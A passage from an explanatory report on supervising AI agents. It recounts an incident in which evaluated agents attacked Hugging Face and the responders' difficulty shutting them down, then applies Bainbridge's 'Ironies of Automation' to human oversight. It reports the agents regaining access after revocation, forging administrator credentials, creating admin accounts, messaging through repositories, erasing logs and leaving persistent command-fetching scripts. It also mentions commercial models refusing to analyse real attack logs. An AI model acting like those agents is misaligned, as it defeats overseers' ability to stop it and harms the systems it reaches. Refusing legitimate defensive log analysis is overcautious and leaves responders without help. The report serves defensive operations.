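Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the defender's side. A language model sorted the company's security telemetry, and several signals together revealed the break-in. Hugging Face then used models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused to analyse the logs because they contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open model on its own servers. A team that uses a hosted model as a monitor should test beforehand whether the model will process logs that contain attack commands.

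Hugging Face later explained that it had reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox the agent had used (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Investigators were lucky that those logs survived, because agents elsewhere in the same incident were trying to erase theirs.

### Stopping an agent and what it has started

Revoking an agent's credentials works only if the team finds all of them, along with anything that can create new ones. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July and blocked the flaw they had used, but agents found another route to the internet by 8 July. On 13 July, agents stole a key that could sign new administrator credentials. On 19 July, a different model in a separate run found key material and forging code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator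 access.

The full shutdown took several days. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, teams reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version. OpenAI says it is building a tool to find and halt every evaluation of a given kind.

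Stopping an agent abruptly can leave a change half finished. Suppose the shop's agent is moving customers' addresses to a new database table and loses its credential after copying 60% of them. If the checkout already reads from the new table, the other 40% of customers will have no address. When the change is harmless in itself, it's better to block new changes and let the agent finish or reverse the current one. If the agent is deleting data, the team should cut it off immediately and repair the damage afterwards. In either case, the agent should have started with a saved recovery plan that an engineer can carry out without the agent's credentials.

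An agent may also have passed work to systems that don't need its credentials. The shop's agent opened a pull request at 03:09, and the pipeline deployed the change at 03:10. Revoking the agent's access between those times wouldn't have stopped the deployment, because the pipeline uses its own credentials.

In the attack on Hugging Face, agents installed a script on the company's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset. Ending the session that installed the script would not have removed it. METR also found agents that set up programs to send information to the message board after their own runs ended.

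To stop an agent completely, the shop would have to close the agent's open pull requests, cancel its queued deployments and scheduled jobs, and stop any other agents it had started. The shared identifiers in the agent trace make these easier to find. The stop controls should also work from an account and a machine that the agent can't reach.

### Can people who only supervise still step in?

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why people may be badly prepared to take over from a machine. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people to watch for failures. Taking over requires unusual skill because the machine has hit a problem it couldn't handle. But people lose skills they don't practise, and someone who hasn't been running the system knows little about its current state. People also struggle to keep watching closely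 when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may require the greatest investment in training people.

An engineer at the shop could approve the agent's rollbacks for a year without doing one by hand, so their first might come on a night when the team has had to shut the agent down.

Anthropic's test of permission prompts supports Bainbridge's point about attention, since people got worse at rejecting dangerous commands over a single session. But experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, so working with an agent doesn't always make people passive. Neither result shows whether engineers lose the ability to repair a system themselves. Testing that would require measuring how well the same engineers repair systems before and after months of supervising an agent.

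METR's investigation illustrates another of Bainbridge's concerns, that people can't fully check a machine that works faster than they do. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and METR often had to rely on conclusions it couldn't verify. But METR also says it couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without the agents, and Hugging Face responded faster because it used models. Giving up automation therefore isn't an obvious remedy for the problems of supervising it.

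Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on work and simulator practice. The shop could have engineers handle some daytime alerts before reading the agent's diagnosis, and practise shutting the agent down in staging every few months. It could start one exercise with a half-finished database change and a pull request in the deployment queue, and measure how long the engineer takes to find both.
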